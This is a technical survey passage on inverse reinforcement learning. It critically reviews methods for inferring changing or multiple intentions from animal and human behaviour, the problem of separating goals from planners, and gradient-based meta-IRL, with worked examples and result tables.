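The maps are not unique. A "water" map with weight a and a "home" map with weight b give the same total reward as a "water plus home" map with weight (a + b)/2 and a "water minus home" map with weight (a − b)/2. The penalties on the maps and weights do not rule out every such mixture, so the total reward at each moment is better evidence than any single map. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) applies the changing weights to patterns of behaviour instead of maps, and infers the reward afterwards.

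### Mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) recorded two cohorts of ten mice moving freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One cohort had restricted access to water and could drink at a port at one end of the labyrinth, at most once every 90 seconds. The other cohort was not thirsty and had no port. Every labyrinth study below uses these recordings.

Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select runs that followed similar paths, 200 from the thirsty cohort and 207 from the other. For the thirsty mice, they recovered one map with a large reward at the water port and another with a large reward at home, by the maze entrance. The port was worth more at first, but home was worth more after about six seconds. A third map duplicated the water map. For the other cohort, they recovered a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the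 maze and made home unattractive. In both cohorts the drifting model predicted held-out runs much better than two methods with a fixed reward, although Ashwood and colleagues had also used those held-out runs to choose its settings.

The model fits one set of curves to all the runs of a cohort, so their smoothness does not show that any one mouse changed its mind gradually. If every mouse switched abruptly, but some after four seconds and others after eight, the fitted weights would still decline smoothly.

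Zhu and colleagues fitted their switching model to the same 200 and 207 runs. They chose two intentions for each cohort using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. The thirsty mice had a "thirsty" intention that led straight to the port and a "tired" one that led back to the entrance, and they switched from thirsty to tired more readily than from tired to thirsty. The other mice had "exploring" and "tired" intentions. The switching model predicted held-out runs better than the drifting model, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function probably describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve.

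The two models differ in too many ways for that comparison to settle the question. The switching model lets each run change at its own time, while the drifting model imposes a common schedule. The switching model is also more flexible because it assigns rewards to actions as well as places. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even with a single intention, when neither model could switch or drift. They also ran their method from ten random starts and kept the one that scored best on the test data.

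*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a model that adds memory in two places. The chance of switching intentions depends on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on its last few locations as well as the current one. These additions suit a task in which a port stops giving water after a mouse drinks, because the mouse then gains nothing by staying.

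SWIRL's two additions were tested separately on 200 simulated trajectories of 500 steps, in which an agent alternated between home and water and could drink only once per visit. Models with place-dependent switching identified the segments reliably, while models without it did worse and varied more between runs. Only the version with both additions recovered the rewards accurately. The simulation contained the dependencies that this version assumes, so the result shows that omitting them reduces accuracy when they exist, not that real mice have them. On two sets of animal recordings, though, SWIRL also outperformed versions without history dependence. In the labyrinth recordings, it identified intentions to seek water, go home and explore.

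With 127 places, a reward that depends on the current and previous place has 127² = 16,129 combinations, and each further step back multiplies that number by 127. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) therefore replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory. At each step the network gives each intention k a weight f_k, and the probability of that intention is proportional to f_k π_k(a_t | s_t).

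In a gridworld where the agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, this model had a slightly lower value loss than the Markov chain, 5.60 against 6.12 under the "abandon" reward and 2.40 against 2.51 under the "goal" reward. A model with a single fixed reward had the lowest loss under "goal" (2.06) but the highest under "abandon" (6.74). In the labyrinth, with three intentions and 238 trajectories of 500 steps from the ten thirsty mice, the network's test log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per step, the typical recorded action had a probability of about 0.52 under the network and 0.48 under SWIRL.

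Even this modest gain may not reflect better prediction, because the network uses the current action to assign the intention, and the intention's policy is then scored on that same action. If there were four actions and four intentions, each always producing a different action, the network could select the matching intention every time and score perfectly without predicting anything. If the test score uses these assignments, it is not comparable with the score of a model that has to predict the action without access to it.

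### One thirst or two intentions

Suppose a small maze has a single junction, with water on one side and the nest on the other. A mouse turns towards the water 90% of the time before drinking, and towards the nest 90% of the time afterwards. A model with a fixed reward that depends only on place must predict the same probabilities on both visits to the junction, and the best fit is 50:50. The model therefore gives the usual pair of choices, water and then nest, a probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.81.

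A switching model fits this behaviour with a water reward and a nest reward, and with drinking as the trigger for the switch. But a single reward fits it just as well if the state includes thirst and drinking removes thirst. Let a thirsty mouse receive log 0.9 = −0.11 for turning towards the water and log 0.1 = −2.30 for turning towards the nest, and swap the two numbers once it has drunk. In the maximum causal entropy model, the value of the junction is then

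$$V=\log\big(e^{-0.11}+e^{-2.30}\big)=\log(0.9+0.1)=0$$

Forced moves have a reward of 0, so every later state has value 0. Only the immediate reward affects the choice, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

The same construction works for any switching model of this kind. It treats the hidden intention as a bodily state, such as thirst, and sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of that action's probability. Every trajectory keeps exactly the same probability, so no number of recordings from this maze could distinguish an animal whose goals change from one whose needs are fixed but whose body water varies.

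The accounts can predict different behavior in a new maze if the rewards take a simpler form, such as a bonus for drinking and a penalty of 1 point per step. Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compute the policy at each moment as if the current reward would never change. In their models, a mouse that wants water now does not plan its trip home. Suppose two ports are equally far from the junction, but a one-way door makes the way home two steps longer from port B than from port A. A mouse with the water intention would choose between them at random. A mouse with one thirst-dependent reward would take the whole trip into account and choose port A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

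Another test would be to give a mouse water before it enters the maze, which would reduce its thirst without a visit to the port. The two labyrinth cohorts come close to this, but the mice that were not thirsty also had no port to visit, so comparing the cohorts cannot separate the effect of thirst from that of the port.

Zhu and colleagues' other experiment illustrates that an inferred intention may not be a goal. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the rewarded spout changed once a mouse was doing well. Across 64 sessions, the model found three intentions. Under "exploitation", mice returned to a spout that had given water and left one that had not, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under "disengaged", they returned to a spout that had given water but chose at random after errors. Under "exploration", which lasted only a few trials and mostly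 occurred just after a change, they switched spouts whether or not the last one had given water. The mice may have wanted water throughout, with only their attention or their beliefs about the rewarded spout changing. The same doubt applies to Sheng and colleagues' segments of human-operated robot movements (approach, grasp, carry and idle), because approaching, grasping and carrying an object can all serve the goal of moving it.

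### How many intentions

If a model with two intentions assigns higher likelihood to held-out runs than a model with one fixed reward, and both models predict each action only from what came before it, then the recorded state lacks information that affects behaviour and persists over time. At the junction, a few dozen runs would be enough to reject a reward that depends only on place.

Determining the number of intentions is harder. In Ashwood and colleagues' simulation, models with two and three goal maps predicted held-out runs equally well, although the true number was two. For the thirsty mice, Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions, while later studies by Ke and colleagues and by Sheng and colleagues reported three, partly because their longer trajectories include more kinds of behaviour. In the spout task, BIC supported either two or three, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because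 it made biological sense.

Sheng and colleagues' scores never settle at all:

| Intentions | Mouse labyrinth | Robot manipulation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

They describe the labyrinth scores as reaching a plateau from four intentions, but the gain from three to four is still about half the gain from two to three. They chose three partly because the task has two known events, drinking and returning home, and their choice of four for the robot was based partly on whether they could name each segment. The scores could rise with more intentions simply because the network has access to the current action, and more intentions can match more actions. They could also rise because of a gradual change, such as a steady fall in thirst. Extra intentions would then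 keep improving the fit, as extra groups do when operators' dislike of grass varies continuously.

The likelihood is even weaker evidence about the rewards inside the intentions. When a reward can take any value for each state and action, as in Zhu and colleagues' and Sheng and colleagues' models, we can find a reward that fits any policy, as we did with the logarithms in the junction example. A high likelihood then shows that the animal has several patterns of behaviour, but those patterns could equally be habits. Sheng and colleagues also tried a version with explicit probabilities for moving between intentions. It reached a similar likelihood, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

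Evidence other than behaviour could narrow the choice. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards inferred from the movements of freely exploring mice had a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, and so accounted for about 9% of the variance. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies discrete switching to people in repeated public good games, where researchers could also ask the players what they were trying to do.

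## Whether demonstrators in one group share a goal

The grouping methods described so far put demonstrations together when a single reward function makes all of them probable. The people behind them may still want different things, because behaviour depends on more than goals. Call the process that turns a goal and an environment into behaviour a *planner*, D. For person i,

$$\pi_i=D_i(w_i,r_i)$$

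where r_i is the reward function and w_i is the environment, including its dynamics. If two people have different policies, then their rewards, environments or planners differ, but the policies alone do not show which.

### From different choices to different goals

To conclude that two people want different things because they behave differently, we have to assume they face the same dynamics and have the same abilities, beliefs and degree of randomness. Each of these assumptions can fail in the front yard, where the paved path takes 4 minutes and the short cut takes 2 minutes but crosses 3 squares of grass. All the operators in the table have the same reward, a loss of 1 point per minute and 1 point per square of grass. The last column gives the loss per square that a learner would infer if it knew the loss per minute and assumed everybody resembled the standard operator.

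| Operator | Takes the paved path | Inferred loss per square |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 73% | 1.00 |
| Robot has worn tyres, so the short cut takes 3 minutes | 88% | 1.33 |
| Steers slowly on grass, so the short cut takes 4 minutes | 95% | 1.67 |
| Does not know that the short cut exists | 100% | no upper limit |
| Chooses more randomly | 62% | 0.83 |
| Chooses more consistently | 98% | 2.00 |

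The last two operators differ only in their *rationality* β (the consistency c_m of the softmax model), which multiplies the gap Δ between the returns of the two routes:

$$p(\text{better route})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

The gap is 1 point for both operators, but β is 0.5 for the more random one and 4 for the more consistent one. The earlier examples all used a β of 1.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that operators share a goal because they behave the same way. An operator with a gap of 2 and a β of 1 takes the paved path 88% of the time, and so does an operator with a gap of 1 and a β of 2. If both lose 1 point per minute, the first loses 1.33 points per square of grass and the second loses 1, so they value grass differently. In the back yard, where the paved path takes 6 minutes, the first operator would take it half the time and the second only 12% of the time.

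Data from a second yard cannot separate β from the overall scale of the reward, for the reason given with the softmax model. It is therefore safer to compare the ratios between feature weights than their sizes. If a learner observes the two operators from the end of the table in both yards and assumes a β of 1, it infers weights of −0.5 and −0.5 for one and −4 and −4 for the other. The sizes are wrong, but both sets of weights correctly count a minute the same as a square of grass. Comparing ratios corrects for differences in randomness but not for worn tyres or ignorance of a route, which affect some options more than others.

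### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a preference for simple explanations does not separate a person's goals from their planning, however much data the learner has. They suppose that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced that policy.

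Any reward could have produced a person's policy π, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Paired with this planner, every reward explains π equally well. Without further assumptions, an agent acting for the person also has no safe policy, because whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

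That planner looks contrived, and a preference for simplicity might be expected to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be turned into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
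2. Three absurd pairs can be built from the policy with very little extra code. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person wants exactly the action they take at each moment and never looks ahead. In the third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst action.
3. These three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

The second absurd pair resembles the reward built from logarithms of action probabilities in the discussion of thirsty mice, which also fitted any behaviour.

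The proof requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. It shows that the absurd accounts are about as simple as any. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex, noting that it has to specify the size of each human bias and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot determine whether a person is pursuing a goal or its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

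The result means that an analyst can assign the same reward to everyone in a dataset and attribute all their differences to their planners. The number of distinct goals in the data therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about planning. However, people often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone.

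### Learning how demonstrators plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether fairly weak assumptions are enough to learn a demonstrator's biases. They assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a separate planner for every task, but a person who maximises one reward on every task still looks the same as one who minimises its negative. So they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks.

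The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs action probabilities. If some rewards are known, the network first learns from those tasks how the demonstrator plans. The learner then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards of the other tasks until the predicted actions match the recorded ones. If no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the learner then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

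The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids. Six made no random errors. One of these was optimal, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents. The learner had 8,000 demonstrated policies. In the first version of the method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The table shows the true reward an agent earned by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the demonstrators in each column.

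| Planner used for inference | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on a noisily rational agent | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planning algorithm | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner mainly protected against choosing the wrong fixed assumption. For demonstrators without noise, it did no better on average than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. It did much better than both fixed assumptions only for the noisy versions of the two agents that overvalued immediate rewards. For those, the score rose from about 76% to 99%, but only if the learner knew some of the rewards.

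Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. But the exact planner scored only 9% when noise was added to the same demonstrator, so exact planning helps only if its assumption about noise is roughly right.

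They also measured how well each method predicted a demonstrator's actions on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. One variant skipped the training on a simulated optimal agent, so it had no basis for assuming that the demonstrator was competent. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 64% with that training. But acting on its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% with the training. The planner and the reward had jointly learned to reproduce the behaviour, and the reward was useless on its own. A grouping method may therefore predict demonstrators' actions well but be wrong about their goals.

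All of this concerns one simulated demonstrator on many tasks. The assumption that several people share a planner is stronger, and Shah and colleagues doubt that even one person has the same biases in different kinds of task.

### When differences in skill help

If the learner knows how people differ in skill, their mistakes can provide information about the reward. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and drivers in training. All have the same reward, and the learner knows an upper limit ξ_i on how much return each weaker expert loses. A candidate reward R has to make the expert's policy π₁ optimal and satisfy

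$$V_R^{\pi_1}(s)-V_R^{\pi_i}(s)\le\xi_i$$

for every weaker expert i and state s.

Suppose the expert in the front yard always takes the paved path, and each minute carries a penalty of 1 point. The expert's behaviour shows only that the penalty for each square of grass is at least 0.67 points. If a novice always takes the short cut, and the learner knows that this loses at most half a point per run compared with the paved path, then the penalty per square must be between 0.67 and 0.83 points.

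A novice adds no information about the reward if they behave exactly like the expert or if their limit ξ_i is too loose to exclude any reward. The constraints affect only actions that the novice takes and the expert does not, so they do not resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. Poiani and colleagues also find that estimating the set of possible rewards takes more data with suboptimal experts than with a single expert, even though the set is smaller.

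The approach assumes a shared goal without testing for one. If the novice took the short cut because they dislike waiting more than the expert does, the learner would treat that preference as a limit on how much the expert dislikes grass. The approach also requires ξ_i in units of a reward that the learner has not yet inferred.

Knowing a demonstrator's bias can also help an observer infer the rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals where that reward is. An observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would draw the wrong conclusion from the same choice.

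### Inferring rewards from fixed records

Most grouping methods have to work out how someone would behave under each candidate reward, which requires a model of the environment or a simulator. Neither may be available for records of real people. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) avoids this step by using the fact that a small change to an optimal policy does not change the expected return.

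Suppose a setting θ controls how far an operator stays from the lawn. Staying slightly farther away adds 2 minutes for every square of grass saved. If the operator's setting is optimal, the gain and the loss must cancel, so one square of grass must matter as much to the operator as 2 minutes. If the two weights have to add up to 1, the learner can work out without planning any routes that they are 2/3 for grass and 1/3 for minutes.

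In general, the expected return is a weighted sum of the expected feature totals ψ(θ), so the condition is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)=G\,\omega=0,\qquad G=\nabla_\theta\psi(\theta)$$

where ω contains the reward weights and G records how each feature total changes with each policy parameter. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a policy with adjustable parameters to the recorded actions, as an ordinary imitator would.
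2. Estimate G from the same recordings, by measuring how the feature totals vary with the actions taken.
3. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that bring Gω closest to zero.

With limited data, the estimate Ĝ is noisy, and often no weights make the product exactly zero. Ramponi and colleagues therefore give less importance to the uncertain parts of the estimate:

$$\min_{\omega\ge0,\ \sum_j\omega_j=1}\ (\hat G\omega)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\omega^{-1}\,(\hat G\omega)$$

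Here Σ_ω is the covariance of the errors in Ĝω. The result also gives the likelihood of one person's data under a given reward, so the researchers can use it in the expectation-maximisation procedure for mixtures described earlier. The user sets the number of groups, and each trajectory must be labelled with the person who produced it.

The constraints on the weights matter for the problem of goals and planners because the condition Gω = 0 cannot by itself distinguish a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises it. If Gω is zero, so is G(−ω). Requiring non-negative weights excludes the reversed reward, but only because the researcher has already decided which direction of each feature is good. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 only sets the scale.

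Randomness in a person's choices remains a problem. Someone who chooses carelessly could get more reward by choosing more consistently, so if the policy's parameters include its degree of randomness, the gradient is not zero even at that person's true reward function. The algorithm then returns the reward function that comes closest to making the careless behaviour optimal.

Ramponi and colleagues first tested the grouping on a simulated grid with puddles. They knew the true rewards, so they could check both whether the agents in a group shared a goal and whether the recovered weights were correct. One agent ignored the puddles and three avoided them. Of those three, one went up first, one went down first and one chose between the two at random. The method grouped these three together despite their different routes, and it was more accurate than Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' maximum likelihood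 version of EM. Data from the agent that went up first were not enough to recover the correct weights, but they were enough when combined with data from the agent that went down first. With 100 demonstrations per agent, the method took 1.5 seconds, while the older one took 93.

### Groups in human data

The same researchers then studied 14 Twitter accounts, asking why their users retweet some posts and not others. They collected 468,304 tweets from the 5,745 accounts that these users followed, between November 2018 and January 2019. The reward had three features: the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of retweets among the last ten posts seen, and the time since the last retweet. With the number of groups set to three, the method found these weights:

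| Accounts | Popularity | Number of retweets | Time since last retweet |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the first group as ordinary users who often retweet popular posts, the second as users who do not want to retweet often, and the third as accounts that retweet everything popular. The first two descriptions are hard to reconcile with the weights. The timing feature grows with the time since the last retweet, so a positive weight rewards waiting in both groups.

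The researchers had no true rewards to compare, so they checked the groups against each account's followers, followed accounts and retweets. These statistics describe behaviour and audience, and the number of retweets is closely related to a feature the method already used. The researchers also inspected the third group and found a bot, a company and two human resources managers. This is better evidence, because the method was not given the account types. It suggests that the groups reflect something real about the users, but a bot may differ from a person in how consistently it acts and how many posts it processes, as well as in its goal.

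The data also do not show which posts a user saw, so the researchers assumed that each user saw each available post with probability 0.01 and drew the posts at random. Many of the decisions "not to retweet" in the data may therefore concern posts that the user never saw. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar problem because it infers Reddit users' rewards from their public actions, which do not distinguish a user who reads a discussion and stays silent from one who never opened it.

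Some of the researchers behind the Twitter study later recorded ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway, for about five and a half hours in total. Everyone drove the same car, so the vehicle could not explain differences in behaviour. An automatic controller managed its speed, and the drivers only chose when to change lanes. The reward penalised staying out of a free right-hand lane, changing lanes, and driving close behind another car. With four groups, the method placed three drivers who kept right and overtook slow cars in one group, and five who mostly wanted a clear road ahead in another. The other two drivers were each in their own group.

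The researchers found that an imitator trained on one driver could fail to predict others in the same group. They take this as a sign that the drivers pursued one goal in different ways, but it would also happen if the drivers had different goals. For each group, they then trained an artificial driver on the inferred reward. The group's members earned more of that reward than other drivers did, and in most groups they earned nearly as much as the artificial driver. This comes closer to testing goals than predicting actions does, because it shows whether the behaviour achieves the supposed goal. But the method fitted each reward to the group's members, so some advantage over other drivers was expected.

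Grouping also cannot separate goals that the features do not distinguish. The feature for distance to the car ahead represents both safety and speed, since the automatic controller slows the car when it gets too close. A driver who fears collisions and a driver in a hurry could both put most of their weight on this feature and end up in the same group.

The same study extends the gradient method to a single person whose goals change. It divides a long record into a set number of periods, fits a reward to each, and chooses the boundaries that make the whole record most probable. The researchers applied it to the operator of the dam on Lake Como in Italy, who must store water for irrigation without flooding the shore. They interpret changes in the operator's behaviour as changes of intention, whether the cause is a change in objectives or in the environment. This drops the first assumption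 in the chain, that the dynamics are the same. An operator with constant priorities might release water differently if the inflow to the lake changed.

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) groups students who use a probability tutoring program. For each problem, students choose whether to solve it alone, study a worked example or work through it with the tutor. Islam gives the example that some students want to learn while others want to finish quickly. The method uses expectation-maximisation with a policy for each group, and describes the situation with more than 140 features. With as few as 24 demonstrations, it predicted students' choices better than four other methods of learning from demonstrations and two reinforcement learning methods.

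This check tests only prediction. Students who all want to learn may still choose differently because they differ in ability, with stronger students solving problems alone and weaker ones studying examples. Grouping them by ability would also improve prediction, unless the features already fully captured ability. The same problem affects Islam's second model, which allows goals to change during a session. His example is a student who first asks for help and later works alone, but a student whose only goal is to learn would do the same as their skill improved.

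Islam also reports a classroom study with 104 undergraduates. A program trained on the choices of 244 earlier students let new students choose formats themselves and intervened only when it disagreed. These students scored higher on the final test than students for whom the tutor chose among the same formats without adapting to the student. After adjustment for initial test scores, they also did better than students whose choices were checked by a program trained on data from 2,716 students. These results support learning from a small set of students' choices, but they do not test the groups, because the classroom program used the single-policy method that the grouping method builds on.

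Payments of known value could test goals more directly. The two operators both choose the paved path 88% of the time, one with a gap of 2 and a β of 1, the other with a gap of 1 and a β of 2. If a researcher offered each a bonus worth 1 point for taking the short cut, the gaps would fall to 1 and 0, and the first operator would take the paved path 73% of the time and the second 50%. The bonus separates strong preferences from consistent choices, as long as it is worth the same to both people. This is again an assumption about what they want, but a researcher can state it openly and vary it, for example by offering a reward other than money.

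## Meta-learning a starting point for reward inference

Gradient-based meta-IRL learns one initial reward function by meta-training on past tasks, whereas grouping methods use their data to explain the people already in the dataset. When the learner receives a few demonstrations of a new task, it runs a few steps of ordinary IRL from that initial reward instead of from random weights.

### A good average or a good start

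The initial reward that adapts best to a new task may not be the one that does best on average over past tasks. Near a task's best reward parameter θ*, the IRL loss is roughly a parabola, ½h(θ − θ*)², where the curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises away from θ*. In maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward, h is the variance of a feature count across the possible routes, so it is large in a yard whose routes differ widely in how much grass they cross. One gradient step of size α multiplies the learner's distance from θ* by 1 − αh.

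Suppose the learner has two past tasks and has to infer only the points lost per square of grass. The right value is 0 in the first task, where the curvature h is 2, and 4 in the second, where h is 0.5. The value with the lowest total loss is 0.8, where the loss is 3.2. After one step of size 0.5 on each task, the first task's loss is 0, but the second's is still 1.44. Starting at 4 instead gives a total loss of 16, all from the first task, but one step on that task's demonstrations reduces it to 0. If both tasks had the same curvature, the value with the lowest total loss would also be the best start.

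### How MandRIL trains the initial reward

Finn, Abbeel and Levine turned this idea into a general algorithm, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Xu and colleagues extended it to IRL in a method they first released in 2018, called MandRIL (for "meta reward and intention learning"). They split each past task's demonstrations into a training set and a test set, and repeat three steps:

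1. For each task i in a batch, start from the shared weights θ and take a maximum entropy IRL step on the training demonstrations. This gives adapted weights φ_i.
2. Measure how well φ_i explains the test demonstrations of the same task.
3. Change θ to lower the total test loss.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i),\qquad \phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

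Ordinary pre-training would minimise the sum of L_i(θ), the losses before adaptation.

The inner gradient is the usual difference between expected and demonstrated visits, J(𝔼[μ] − μ_D), where J contains the derivatives of the rewards with respect to the network's weights. The third step needs the chain rule, because changing θ also changes the gradient that produced φ_i:

$$\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i)=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i)$$

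For the parabola, the factor in brackets is 1 − αh. It was zero for the first task above, so that task had no influence on the best start.

The second derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla^2L^{\text{train}}=\sum_j\big(\mathbb E[\mu_j]-\mu_{D,j}\big)\nabla^2r_j+J\,C\,J^{\top},\qquad C_{jk}=\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\mu_j]}{\partial r_k}$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the reward network, and the second from how predicted visits change with the reward. Xu and colleagues' printed formula keeps only the diagonal of C, which holds the effect of each place's reward on visits to that place. But a higher reward on one route also makes the robot less likely to take the others. In the front yard, a small increase in the paved path's return raises that path's probability by about 0.2 per point and lowers the short cut's by the same amount.

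To find 𝔼[μ], the learner has to solve for the maximum entropy policy under the current reward and work out which states that policy visits. It does this for each task, once at θ and again at φ_i. The researchers use batches of 16 tasks, so one update of θ requires solving for 32 policies, or 64 if the inner loop takes three steps. The learner also needs to know the dynamics, and the environment must have a finite number of states.

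### Gradient steps as a prior

Suppose a learner sees one run on the paved path in the front yard and takes one step of size 0.2. The table compares two starting points, listing the weight on minutes first and the weight on grass second.

| Start | After one step | Predicted paved path, front yard | Predicted paved path, back yard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 0 | 0.20, −0.30 | 79% | 85% |
| −1, −0.5 | −0.75, −0.87 | 75% | 41% |
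| True weights: −1, −1 | – | 73% | 27% |

The two adapted rewards fit the front yard about equally well, but the first one rewards taking longer and fails in the back yard. Every gradient step in the front yard changes the weights on minutes and grass in the ratio 2 to −3, so 3 × (weight on minutes) + 2 × (weight on grass) keeps its starting value no matter how many steps the learner takes. The learner has to get the right value for this sum from other yards, as it does with a shared prior.

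The starting point thus acts like the population mean in a hierarchical model. If the loss is exactly quadratic and αh lies between 0 and 1, k steps move the estimate a fraction w of the way from the start to the task's own best value:

$$w=1-(1-\alpha h)^k$$

A Gaussian prior centred on the start gives the same answer if its variance is

$$\tau^2=\frac1h\left(\frac{1}{(1-\alpha h)^k}-1\right)$$

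With h = 1 and α = 0.2, one step corresponds to a prior variance of 0.25, five steps to about 2 and twenty to about 86, so more steps mean a weaker prior. This variance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss, unlike the population variance in a hierarchical model.

Xu and colleagues point out that this equivalence is exact only when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the parameters, as it is for the mean of a Gaussian. The maximum entropy likelihood is not quadratic even when the reward is linear, because it contains log Z, so the equivalence holds only approximately near the starting point. They call it a coarse approximation for deep networks and doubt that the adapted weights are the most probable ones under the implied prior.

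Their own practice also departs from it. They found that results kept improving with up to 20 steps on a new task, even when meta-training had used only one. In the Gaussian picture, this amounts to learning the prior's centre under a tight prior, then inferring the new task's reward under a loose one. Their gradient also averages over demonstrations, as Gleave and Habryka's did, so with a fixed number of steps, adding demonstrations does not weaken the pull towards the starting point.

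### Tests on maps and houses

The first test, SpriteWorld, is a grid of 400 squares that the reward network receives as a small colour image. Each task places three objects from a video game on random terrain, one as the goal and two as obstacles. The penalty for a step is 1 on dirt, 2 on grass and 8 on an obstacle. The learner received demonstrations in one arrangement, and the researchers then measured the expected value difference in a new arrangement of the same objects, where a memorised path would be useless.

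With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost substantially less value than the alternatives, including on objects not seen in meta-training. Learning from scratch matched it at about 20 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues also tried two networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input instead of adapting by gradient steps. Both fitted the demonstrated arrangement but did badly in the new one.

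Pre-training on the average gradient of all tasks did worse than starting from random weights, which is negative transfer. A likely reason is that each object is the goal in about a third of the tasks that contain it and an obstacle in the rest. The average reward would then penalise every object, and the learner would have to undo that penalty for the new goal.

The second test used 1,413 tasks in simulated houses. In the 697 navigation tasks, the agent had to reach an object or a room, and in the 716 pick-and-place tasks it also had to carry an object somewhere. MandRIL trained on 1,004 tasks and was tested on the rest, of which 236 used new combinations of objects and places in the same houses and 173 took place in new houses. It had five demonstrations of each new task. The objects in its images were already labelled by type, so it did not have to learn to recognise them. The table gives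 success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Pick, known houses | Navigate, known houses | Pick, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL after average pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Copying actions, no reward | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

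The last row confirms that meta-training produced a reward that adapts well and not one that works well by itself. (Xu and colleagues also print totals for MandRIL of 77.3% in known houses and 82.6% in new ones, but its separate columns imply about 72% and 80%.)

The gain over learning from scratch was 8 to 10 points for pick-and-place and at most 3 for navigation. Learning from scratch was a strong baseline because a learner that solves for policies processes every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average. MandRIL scored higher in new houses than in the training houses, probably because the tasks there were easier, since learning from scratch also scored higher in the new houses and makes no use of the training ones.

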